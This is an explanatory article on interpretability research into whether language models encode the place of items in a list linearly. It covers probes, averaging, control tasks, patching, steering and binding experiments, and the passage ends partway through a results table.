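# Linear representations of structural position in language models

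## What does it mean to say that a model stores position linearly?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Much of the text these models process has structural positions, such as items in a list, columns in a table, places along a line of limited length, and levels in a nested expression. To name the third item of a list reliably, a model must somehow encode which item is third. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have repeatedly proposed that this encoding has a simple geometric form, which they usually call "linear". The word is used for at least four claims that differ greatly in strength, and an experiment that supports one may not support the others.

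One short text can illustrate all the basic terms: *Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. Carol eats the plum. David eats the fig. What does Carol eat?* Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave several language models lists like this one and measured how the models' internal vectors changed with the question.

### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Inside each layer, attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every token, and the larger the inner product of one token's query with another token's key, the more information the head carries from the second token to the first. A small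 network then transforms each token's vector separately.

The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer. It is also called the residual stream at that token, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. In the middle layers, the hidden state at "plum" may encode that the word names a fruit, that Carol eats it, and that it belongs to the third sentence. The hidden state at the question's last token may encode which sentence the question is about. Position can therefore be encoded at the item or at the question, and experiments differ in which hidden states they test.

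Each hidden state is a vector, and each number in it is a coordinate of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through that space. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, the combinations of two directions form a plane.

### Token position and structural position

If every word and punctuation mark in the example is one token, "plum" has token position 14, its running index in the text. Its structural position is 3, because it belongs to the third fact in the list. Inserting "at breakfast" in the first sentence changes its token position to 16 but leaves its structural position at 3. The two are hard to tell apart in a list this regular, because each fact is five tokens long and a measurement of one position is nearly a measurement of the other.

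*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that if a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) used attention alone, no layer's output could take the order of the tokens into account. Designers have made transformers sensitive to order in more than one way.

Older GPT-style models add a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) gives the formula eₜ = E(xₜ) + pₜ, where E(xₜ) is the token's vector and pₜ is the vector for position t. More recent models mostly use rotary encoding. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this method as rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with token position, without adding anything to the input. When an attention head takes the inner product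 of a query at position m and a key at position n, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on n − m, so the head receives the distance between the tokens rather than their absolute positions.

The causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also provides information about order. The first token draws on one vector, the second on two, and so on. A model without any positional encoding can learn something about order from this difference, but not everything. In experiments reported in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only the mask could learn a bias toward the beginning of a sequence, while models with a positional encoding could also learn one toward the end.

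Rotary models do recover some absolute position this way. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*) measured how much absolute position improved a prediction of attention scores that already accounted for every possible distance between tokens. They found an absolute-position signal in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Removing the causal mask reduced it to between 9% and 35% of its original size. They traced the remainder to the residual stream, specifically to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so gives later tokens a fixed reference point. Nearly all of the signal was in the first 25 tokens.

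Position vectors that are part of a model's design also show up in its hidden states. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024), an earlier study of models that are now old, averaged the hidden states at each token position over thousands of texts. In GPT-2, which has learned position vectors, these averages were large, measuring 0.84 on a scale where 1 would match the whole spread of the hidden states. They measured 0.14 on the same texts in Llama 2, which has rotary encoding. In both models the averages lay close to a subspace of around ten dimensions, and across the models studied they typically traced a smooth curve, often a spiral.

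None of this machinery contains an entry for "third fact". If a model represents structural position, it must have learned during training to compute it from cues such as full stops and repeated sentence frames. Nobody designed that computation, so we can only learn the representation's form through experiments.

### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states from many lists, labels each with the position of the fact in question (1, 2, 3 or 4), and fits a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, plus a constant, to predict the label as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on lists that were not used to fit it. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), which studies ordered quantities in general, used 4,000 hidden states to fit each probe and 1,000 to test it.

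The usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores one, always guessing the average scores zero, and a prediction worse than that scores below zero (*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, 2026).

Principal components describe the shape of the data without fitting anything to the labels. They are the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. In the example, one would average the hidden states of all questions about first facts, do the same for second, third and fourth facts, and compute the principal components of the four averages. If the first component accounts for almost all of the variance, the averages lie nearly on a line. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* cautions that the averages can line up while the individual hidden states scatter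 widely around them, so a dominant first component is necessary but not sufficient for a one-dimensional code.

Both instruments only measure hidden states. Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with its value from another input and records how the output changes. One could run the example with the question about Carol, store the hidden state at the last token, then run it with the question about Bob and insert the stored vector at the same place. If the model now answers "plum", the patched vector carried what determined the answer. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual routine of repeating the replacement at every layer to find where it changes the output. In steering, a simpler intervention, one subtracts the average hidden state for questions about second facts from the average for questions about third facts, then adds the difference to the hidden state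 in a new list, which should shift the answer from the second fact to the third.

The interventions are needed because a successful probe is weak evidence about what the model does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that any kind of probe may find information in a hidden state that no later layer uses. One remedy, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's performance suffers. A probe may also succeed for purely mathematical reasons, because a large enough set of nonlinear functions of the input, even random ones, allows a linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that a high R² is equally consistent with the quantity spanning the dominant directions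 of the space and with it accounting for a small share of the variance in a space large enough to encode nearly everything.

### The two hypotheses

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the older of the two general hypotheses about such codes. As *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restates it, a linear subspace of the model's representation space contains all of the information about a given concept. Any hidden state then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part orthogonal to it. Guerner and colleagues require the part inside to keep all of the information about the concept and nothing else, and the orthogonal part to keep all other information and nothing about the concept.

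Deleting the right subspace for a concept may not remove all information about that concept from a hidden state. Suppose that in some language one verb occurs only in the plural and another only in the singular. After the subspace for grammatical number is deleted, the verb's identity still reveals its number, so removing every trace of number would require deleting the verb's identity too. The list has the same problem if Alice always comes first, because her name then reveals her position. Guerner and colleagues therefore combine the part of one hidden state that lies inside the subspace with the part of another that lies outside it, as if the two were independent, and measure information on these artificial combinations. In their experiments, a single direction was enough to control the number of the verb that a model produced in English, but not grammatical gender in French, so the hypothesis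 needs separate evidence for each concept.

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models represent features of the input, such as "is a question" or "mentions a dog", as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and the dispute is now over the strong form.

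Neither form settles much about structural position. The weak form is compatible with any result, because position may not be among the features it covers. The strong form implies that position is stored linearly, but there is no independent reason to believe the strong form. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies one feature, one model, one layer and one set of inputs, and whether the feature can merely be decoded or the model also uses it. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. They cite a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes on the hidden states separated black from white discs with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. A place in a list could likewise be defined as a count of facts, names or tokens.

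### Four claims

Let h(C, p) be the hidden state at the last token of a question about the fact at place p in a list C. "The model stores position linearly" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | In symbols | In the list of four facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear decodability | w·h(C, p) + b ≈ p, with one w and b for all lists | One weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state gives the place of the fact |
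| 2. Low-dimensional subspace | Position changes h only within a subspace S of few dimensions, and changing the part of h in S changes behaviour | Replacing only the part in S moves the answer to another fact |
| 3. Shared additive offset | h(C, p) ≈ c + aₚ, where c depends only on the list and aₚ only on the place | Going from the second fact to the third adds a₃ − a₂, whoever eats whatever |
| 4. Straight-line code | aₚ ≈ a₁ + (p − 1)u | The steps from first to second, second to third and third to fourth fact are the same vector u |

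The equation for claim 3 is the core of Zhou's ordinal addressing hypothesis, where c is a "context offset" and aₚ is a "fact address". For token position, Song and Zhong similarly split hidden states into an overall mean, a part for the position, a part for the text and a remainder. Any data can be split this way by taking averages. Claim 3 is true to the extent that the remainder is small.

Most theory of linear representation concerns concepts with two values, such as male and female or singular and plural. For those, claim 4 cannot fail, since two points always lie on a line. Position has many values, so their arrangement is a separate question. The weaker claims are also more informative when there are more values. Four averages always fit into three dimensions, so finding that position occupies a three-dimensional subspace is uninformative for a list of four facts but would be striking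 for a hundred places. If the four averages do not lie in a plane, some weighted sum assigns them exactly the values 1, 2, 3, 4, and another assigns them exactly 3, 1, 4, 2. A probe on the averages would then be perfect even if the model did not represent the second fact as coming between the first and the third.

Claims 1 and 3 are independent. A probe may be able to read position even if each list moves the hidden state in its own way. It is also possible that every list adds the same offsets, but the list's own contribution c varies so much along the same directions that no probe can recover position from a single hidden state. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a general version of this distinction. It defines linear representation as the hidden state being a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, and linear accessibility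 as linear probes being able to recover those values. If at most k of m features are active at once, some nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k), but linear accessibility requires a number that grows roughly with k².

The distinction matters for steering because the vector used to read a feature can differ from the vector needed to change it. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, position p adds p·(1, 0) to the hidden state and some property q of the content adds q·(1, 1). The hidden state is then (p + q, q). The probe (1, −1) recovers position perfectly, since (p + q) − q = p, but adding that same vector to the hidden state raises position by two and lowers the content property by one. Changing position alone requires adding a multiple of (1, 0), a direction that can't be determined from the probe.

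The later sections name the claim on which each result bears.

### Points on a half circle

A curved code can produce numbers similar to those of a straight one, so it is easy to underestimate the gap between claim 1 and claim 4. For example, suppose positions are spread evenly over a half circle, so that the position with angle θ, between 0 and π, has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). These points do not lie on a line, but we can still fit a linear probe to predict θ from the coordinates.

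The second coordinate is of no use to the probe. It rises in the first half and falls in the second, and its covariance with θ is zero. The first coordinate has variance 1/2 and a covariance with θ of −2/π, and θ itself has variance π²/12. Hence

R² = (2/π)² ÷ (1/2 · π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

The principal components hardly make the curvature more obvious. The variance is 1/2 along the first coordinate and 1/2 − 4/π², or about 0.095, along the second, so the first component holds about 84% of the total. A reader who sees this and an R² of 0.986 could easily conclude that the points lie along a line with some noise.

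The probe's errors are systematic, however. On a scale of 100 positions, the probe is typically off by about 3.5 positions, but at the two ends it is off by about 9.5, always towards the middle. This curve would be visible in a plot of the errors against the true position, but not in a single R².

The difference matters as soon as someone intervenes. If seven positions lie on the half circle, 30 degrees apart, the steps in the middle are almost four times as long along the first coordinate as those at the ends, and the direction of the step turns by 150 degrees between the first step and the last. Suppose someone takes the vector from the first position to the second and adds it to the sixth, hoping to reach the seventh. The result is the point (−1, 1), which lies outside the half circle in the direction midway between the fifth and sixth positions, half a place back from where it started.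 The linear probe would still read this point as the seventh position, because it uses only the first coordinate, which is the same for both.

The half circle satisfies claim 1 and occupies only two dimensions. If each list only shifts the whole half circle, claim 3 also holds exactly, because the step from the second position to the third is the same vector in every list. Only claim 4 fails, because the step from the fifth position to the sixth is a different vector. Real models produce such cases too. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve, and a linear probe for that count reached an R² of 0.985 in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026).

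## How can an experiment tell position apart from content?

A linear probe can reach a high R² for structural position without reading structural position. In a list as regular as the one about Alice and her friends, the token index and several other properties change along with the place. The third fact has more text and more full stops before it than the second, and it is about a different person. If the hidden state encodes any of these differences, a probe trained on such lists may predict the right place every time. An experiment therefore needs lists in which these properties vary separately from the place, and it needs to compare each probe or intervention with one that should fail.

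### What changes along with the place

| What changes with the place | In the list of four facts | Design that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| Token index | The food at place p is token 5p − 1 | Filler text of varying length before the list |
| Elapsed text since the list began | Every fact adds five tokens | Filler between the facts, or facts of unequal length |
| Particular names | Alice always comes first | Reordering, so that each name occurs in each place, and new names in the test lists |
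| Number of delimiters | The third fact follows two full stops | Extra sentences that state no fact, or abbreviations with a full stop |
| Fraction of the list already read | The third fact is always three quarters of the way through | Lists of varying length |

Filler words can change an item's token index without changing its place in the list. In the original list, "pear" is the second item and token 9. Three extra words make it token 12, whether they come before the first item ("At breakfast today Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear") or between the two ("Alice eats the apple. After a while Bob eats the pear"). A longer opening can make the first item token 12, as in "This is what we saw at breakfast: Alice eats the apple". A probe that had learned from regular lists to calculate the place from the token index would output (12 + 1)/5 = 2.6 in all three cases, while a probe that read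 the place would output 2, 2 and 1.

Only filler between the facts changes the distance between them. Filler before the list leaves "pear" eight tokens after "Alice", as in the original, while adding "After a while" between the facts increases the distance to eleven. This matters for models with rotary encoding because their attention heads receive distances between tokens. Filler before the list would not change a code for the distance from the start of the list. Zhou compared order with distance in this way on fact lists, and a later section gives the results.

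The amount of filler matters too. Suppose an experimenter puts 0, 5, 10 or 15 tokens in front of the lists, each equally often. The probe that relies on the token index now overestimates the place by 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its R² falls from 1 to −1.8. This drop shows the probe's reliance on the token index, but the hidden state might still encode the place in some other direction. To find out, the experimenter has to fit a new probe on lists with filler and compare its R² with that of a probe given only the token index, rather than with zero. This baseline is 0.5 with the four filler lengths above, because later tokens still tend to belong to later facts, and about 0.04 with twenty filler lengths between 0 and 95 tokens.

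An experiment that uses lists of names needs to both reorder the names and test the probe on new ones. Reordering ensures that a name no longer predicts its position. Testing on new names shows whether the probe's direction also works for names that were not in its training data.

Delimiters pose a different problem, because a model can sensibly find the third fact by counting full stops. Adding a filler sentence such as "It was raining." between two facts shows whether the model counts facts or sentences. The same question applies to column separators in tables, covered in a later section.

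If every list has four facts, an experiment can't separate a fact's place p from the fraction of the list already read, p/4, or from its place counted from the end, because p determines both. Using lists of four and eight facts separates these quantities. For example, the third fact is three quarters of the way through the shorter list and three eighths of the way through the longer one. This confound affects the question more than the items, because the question comes after the whole list and can draw on all of it. The causal mask hides later tokens from an item, so its hidden state can't depend on the list's length unless the text announces it in advance.

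Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combined several of these designs to study how models keep different contexts apart. Their texts gave one object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and then mentioned the object again. If the clause about reality always came first, a code for the first clause would look like a code for reality, so they crossed clause order with the context the question asked about. They also added filler sentences without colours. A probe trained on one object and tested on another still distinguished painting from reality with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00. A study of position needs the same crossing, but with order as the target and context as the confound.

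### Separating position from text by averaging

If content varies independently of position, averaging can separate the two without a probe. Song and Zhong did this for token position. They arranged the hidden states of one layer in a grid, with a row for each text c and a column for each token position t, and wrote each hidden state as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the mean of the whole grid, pos(t) is the mean of column t minus μ, ctx(c) is the mean of row c minus μ, and resid(c, t) is the remainder. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance.

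A column mean includes whatever the texts have in common at that position. If every text began with "Alice", pos(1) would include the effect of that name. Averaging over 6,400 varied texts removes most such effects, but their openings might still resemble one another. Song and Zhong also ran BLOOM, an open model from 2022, on sequences of random tokens, which have no typical openings. The position means still lay close to a subspace of about ten dimensions, as they had on ordinary text.

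The next table gives their measurements on web text, averaged over layers. The size of the position means is relative to the hidden states, and two vectors with a cosine of zero are orthogonal.

| Model | Dimensions of the position means | Relative size of the position means | Cosine between position means and text means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
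| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Averaging guarantees that position means and text means are uncorrelated across the grid, but it doesn't force the cosines between them to be small, because they could still point in the same direction. Song and Zhong put the cosine for random vectors at about 0.1, so their description of the two parts as nearly orthogonal fits GPT-2 and BERT. It fits Llama 2 less well, because that model's cosine rises to 0.32 on Wikipedia text.

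Where near-orthogonality holds, replacing the average contribution of position has little effect on the average contribution of the text. Near-orthogonality also helps to explain attention. The score between two tokens is a product of their hidden states, so it splits into a position–position part, a content–content part and two mixed parts. In the GPT-2 heads that Song and Zhong examined, the position–position part accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content part accounted for attention to earlier copies of the same token.

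Near-orthogonality does not show that position adds the same vector in every text (claim 3). Take two texts, A and B, with two positions each, and let the hidden states be (1, −1) and (−1, −1) in A, and (−3, 1) and (3, 1) in B. The position means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the text means are (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the position means are exactly orthogonal to the text means. But moving from the first position to the second adds (−2, 0) in A and (6, 0) in B. This difference between the texts is entirely in the remainder, which a comparison of means leaves out. Song and Zhong call the remainder "not negligible" and note that it contains information about particular tokens.

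A test of claim 3 should therefore report how much the remainder contributes. Steele and colleagues did this for objects and contexts. In three models, the sum of an object vector and a context vector accounted for 92% to 95% of the variance, leaving 5% to 8% for everything that depends on the combination. Like probes, averages over position don't show whether the model uses the information.

### Control tasks for probes

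A probe may also memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

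A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the real-task accuracy minus the control-task accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

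An experiment could scramble the position labels so that places 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 1, 4 and 2. With only four places this is a weak control, since a linear probe may fit the scrambled order just as well. With forty places in a subspace of a few dimensions, a linear probe could not fit most scrambled orders. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each name a random number from 1 to 4. A probe that predicts those numbers well can recognise names, and may have used the names on the real task.

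*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a case where position is the confound. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by telling positions apart. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the shuffled version, with mean margins of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those probes must have detected something other than position. To test a probe for structural position, one could shuffle the structural position labels among hidden states with the same token index. The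 margin over the shuffled version would then measure what the probe detects beyond the index.

Shuffling all labels at once is more common but less informative. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed models for geographical knowledge, used this control for numerical targets. It reported 1 − (the probe's error on the real labels ÷ its mean error over ten random shuffles), so a probe that does no better on the real labels than on shuffled ones scores zero. But full shuffling breaks the labels' link to the token index as well as to the place, so a probe that reads only the index would pass easily. The control detects overfitting but rules out none of the confounds in the first table.

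*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hidden states encode which word they belong to, so they supply part of what the control task requires. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe relied on, not as evidence that the property is missing.

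### Random directions and erasure

Another reason interventions need baselines is that adding any sufficiently long vector to a hidden state can change the output, whatever its direction. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length.

Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) steered the language in which models answer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding a vector along the English–Chinese direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters from 0 to 0.994, while random vectors of the same length raised it to 0.027. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random vectors also shifted the language to some extent, so the same steering result would be weaker evidence there.

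One random vector is not enough for a baseline, because the effect varies widely between draws. Steele and colleagues found that three random draws at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of the answers, so with a single draw they could have concluded either that their own direction worked or that it didn't. They therefore used twenty draws and gave each the same choice of steering strengths as the direction under test. For position, a stricter baseline would be the difference vector between two names or two topics, since hidden states vary along such directions and the model is likely to respond to them.

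Erasure asks whether the model needs a direction. Srivastav's formula for a direction d of length one is

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d,

which sets the hidden state's coordinate along d to its average and leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged. In Qwen, erasing the language direction in early and middle layers had no effect on answers to Chinese prompts. Erasing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176.

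Erasing all linear information about the token index cannot replace filler, because in a regular list the place is a linear function of the index and is erased too. Erasure can also leave information behind. If positions lie on the half circle described earlier, deleting the first coordinate makes every linear probe fail, but the second coordinate still distinguishes the middle from the ends.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, distinguish erasure, which tests whether a variable is necessary, from editing, which tests whether changing it has a predictable effect. They edited verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favors "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". When they replaced each verb's bias with its opposite, the relation between bias and the model's later sentence preferences reversed. When they gave all verbs the same bias, the relation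 nearly disappeared. Structural position needs the same kind of test, because increasing the edit to a code for position should make the model produce the second, third or fourth item in turn.

They also warn that when data has few distinct values, a direction fitted in the full space can pick up chance patterns in the sample. Their 2,200 vectors covered only 22 verbs, so they restricted the fit to the leading principal components to reduce the problem. The same concern applies to a list of four facts, which has only four values.

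### When patching a subspace misleads

A direct test of claim 2 patches only the part of the hidden state that lies in the proposed subspace. For one direction v of length one, patching from input A into input B gives

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

The coordinate along v now comes from A, and everything orthogonal to v still comes from B. The two inputs should contain different content. Suppose the question in A is about the third fact in a list with other foods, and the question in B is about the second fact in the list about Alice and her friends. If v encodes position, the patched model should output "plum", the third food in B. If it outputs the third food in A, the patch transferred content.

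Distributed alignment search finds such a subspace by training. As *MIB* (2025) explains, the method learns k orthogonal vectors, patches the part of the hidden state in their span, and adjusts the vectors until the model's output matches what the hypothesis predicts. The model's weights stay fixed.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch of this kind can succeed without finding a variable that the model uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3,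 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x. The patch produces this result by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, while leaving the third unchanged.

The same thing happened with a structural position in GPT-2. The model had to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one component, the small network inside layer 8 (counting from zero), contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that component to control the signal. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, on test texts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. But three quarters of the component's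 dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Replacing the whole component's activity slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The researchers could also find a more effective direction after replacing the component's weights with random numbers.

By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads can't read still left a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such patches, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token has to pass through it.

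In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a hidden state naturally varies in directions that don't affect later components, so a good direction may also have a part that doesn't affect them. In the copying network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) has such a part, because moving along (0, −1, 2) leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this direction gives 1.8, while patching with the full direction gives 5.

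That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 under the rescaled test, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones, so the evidence has to come from real models.

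Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 result are more persuasive. The direction in the layer 8 component changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large relative reduction may mean little if the initial preference was small. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is important. The two groups agree on where GPT-2 keeps the order of the names. Wu and colleagues changed 70% of the answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the component.

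Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts to make the model swap one for the other. A direction trained on a single pair only needs to produce one known answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. But this doesn't remove the problem in the first experiment, where the direction had passed a test on new names and templates.

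### What a learned subspace adds

In 2026, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find what they call a space index, a code for the context in which a value holds. A "mental space", in linguistics, is a context such as a painting, a belief or a memory. In Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes at the later mention of the cup recovered its real colour with 0.96 accuracy and its colour in the painting with 0.94 accuracy, where guessing would give 0.25. The model therefore held both colours, and the remaining question was what selects between them.

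The simplest candidate direction was the average hidden state for paintings minus the average for reality. Steering with this difference changed 48% of the answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for the twenty random directions. Patching led to the same conclusion as steering for hand-built directions but not for learned ones.

| Subspace patched | Share of answers that switched to the painting's colour |
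|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| One hand-built direction | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
| Two learned directions | 0.967 |
| Four learned directions | 1.000 |

The baseline is high because the patched-in text mentioned the same painting colour, which leaked through any direction. The relevant measure is therefore the margin over the baseline, which was stable over three runs. On average, a single learned direction switched 96% of the answers, compared with 59% for the hand-built direction and 56% for a random one. Because of the leak, the learned subspace might also have carried a colour instead of a context, so Steele and colleagues patched from texts in which the painting had a different colour. The model then mostly answered with the painting's colour from its own text, and the colour from the patched-in text appeared at a rate of at most 0.13. This result is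 more direct evidence for an index than the perfect score in the table.

Training a direction helps because a difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes two groups of hidden states, whether or not later layers respond to it. Training uses the model's response and can find directions that affect this response even if they account for little of the variance. Claim 2 may therefore still be true if a hand-built direction for "third item" fails to steer a model.

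Training may find a way to control the output that the model does not normally use. Steele and colleagues cite a proof that unrestricted nonlinear maps can make any network match any algorithm, and note that their own map is linear. Using a linear map reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 was also linear. Transfer to other contexts is better evidence. In Qwen, an eight-dimensional subspace trained on one type of context switched 81% to 85% of the answers for other types, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces of the same size. A subspace trained on one wording for paintings also worked on at least 98% of the texts with three other wordings.

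A subspace that controls one answer may not control others that depend on the same information. In one experiment, the text gave a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour Qwen reported did so every time, but it never changed which person Qwen assigned the object to. Likewise, a subspace that controls which item a model names may not control its answer to "How many people come before Carol?"

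The two contexts in this experiment have no order, so it bears on claim 2 but can't test how positions are arranged within a subspace. For a list, an experimenter could train the subspace on the first, second and fourth places and then patch in the third. Success would show that the same few directions also work for a place left out of training. To test for equal steps along a line (claim 4), the experimenter would have to construct the third place's coordinates from the other three and check whether the model then outputs the third item.

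## Do models mark the items in a list by their order?

Suppose a language model reads that coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H, and then has to complete "Box Z contains the". To answer "coffee", it has to keep track of which object goes with which box, which psychologists call the binding problem. It could copy each object into the hidden state of its box, so that the state at "Z" also contains "coffee". Or it could attach the same mark to a box and its object, then look for the object whose mark matches Box Z's. These marks could be arbitrary labels, or they could record the pair's place in the list. If they record the place, the model has a code for structural position and uses it even for questions that have nothing to do with order.

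### Marks that an experimenter can swap

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of marks in the Pythia and LLaMA models, which are now old. A typical text stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the hidden states at "Bob" and "Thailand" each contain the word plus a mark, called a binding ID, and that the model answers by matching the marks.

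If this is right, one country's hidden states should be interchangeable with another's. Feng and Steinhardt saved the hidden states at a country's token in one text and patched them into the same place in another. LLaMA 30B then paired the new country with the original person, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced both a name and its country, the model gave the new country for the new name and did not clearly favor any country for the old name. They call this property factorizability.

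Their second prediction was position independence, meaning that the model's pairing of names and countries doesn't depend on their token positions. In a model with rotary encoding, an experimenter can change the token position that attention heads assign to a stored hidden state without changing the state. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names past each other, one token at a time, until they had swapped positions. A model that paired names and countries by token position should have switched its answers, but the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured the later country no matter whom the question was about.

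They then tested whether the mark is a vector that the model adds to the word's own vector. If so, the hidden state at country a in pair k would be f(a) + b(k), where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. They estimated b(2) − b(1) by averaging over 500 texts with varied names and countries. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap their marks. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by the original text.

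| Marks exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
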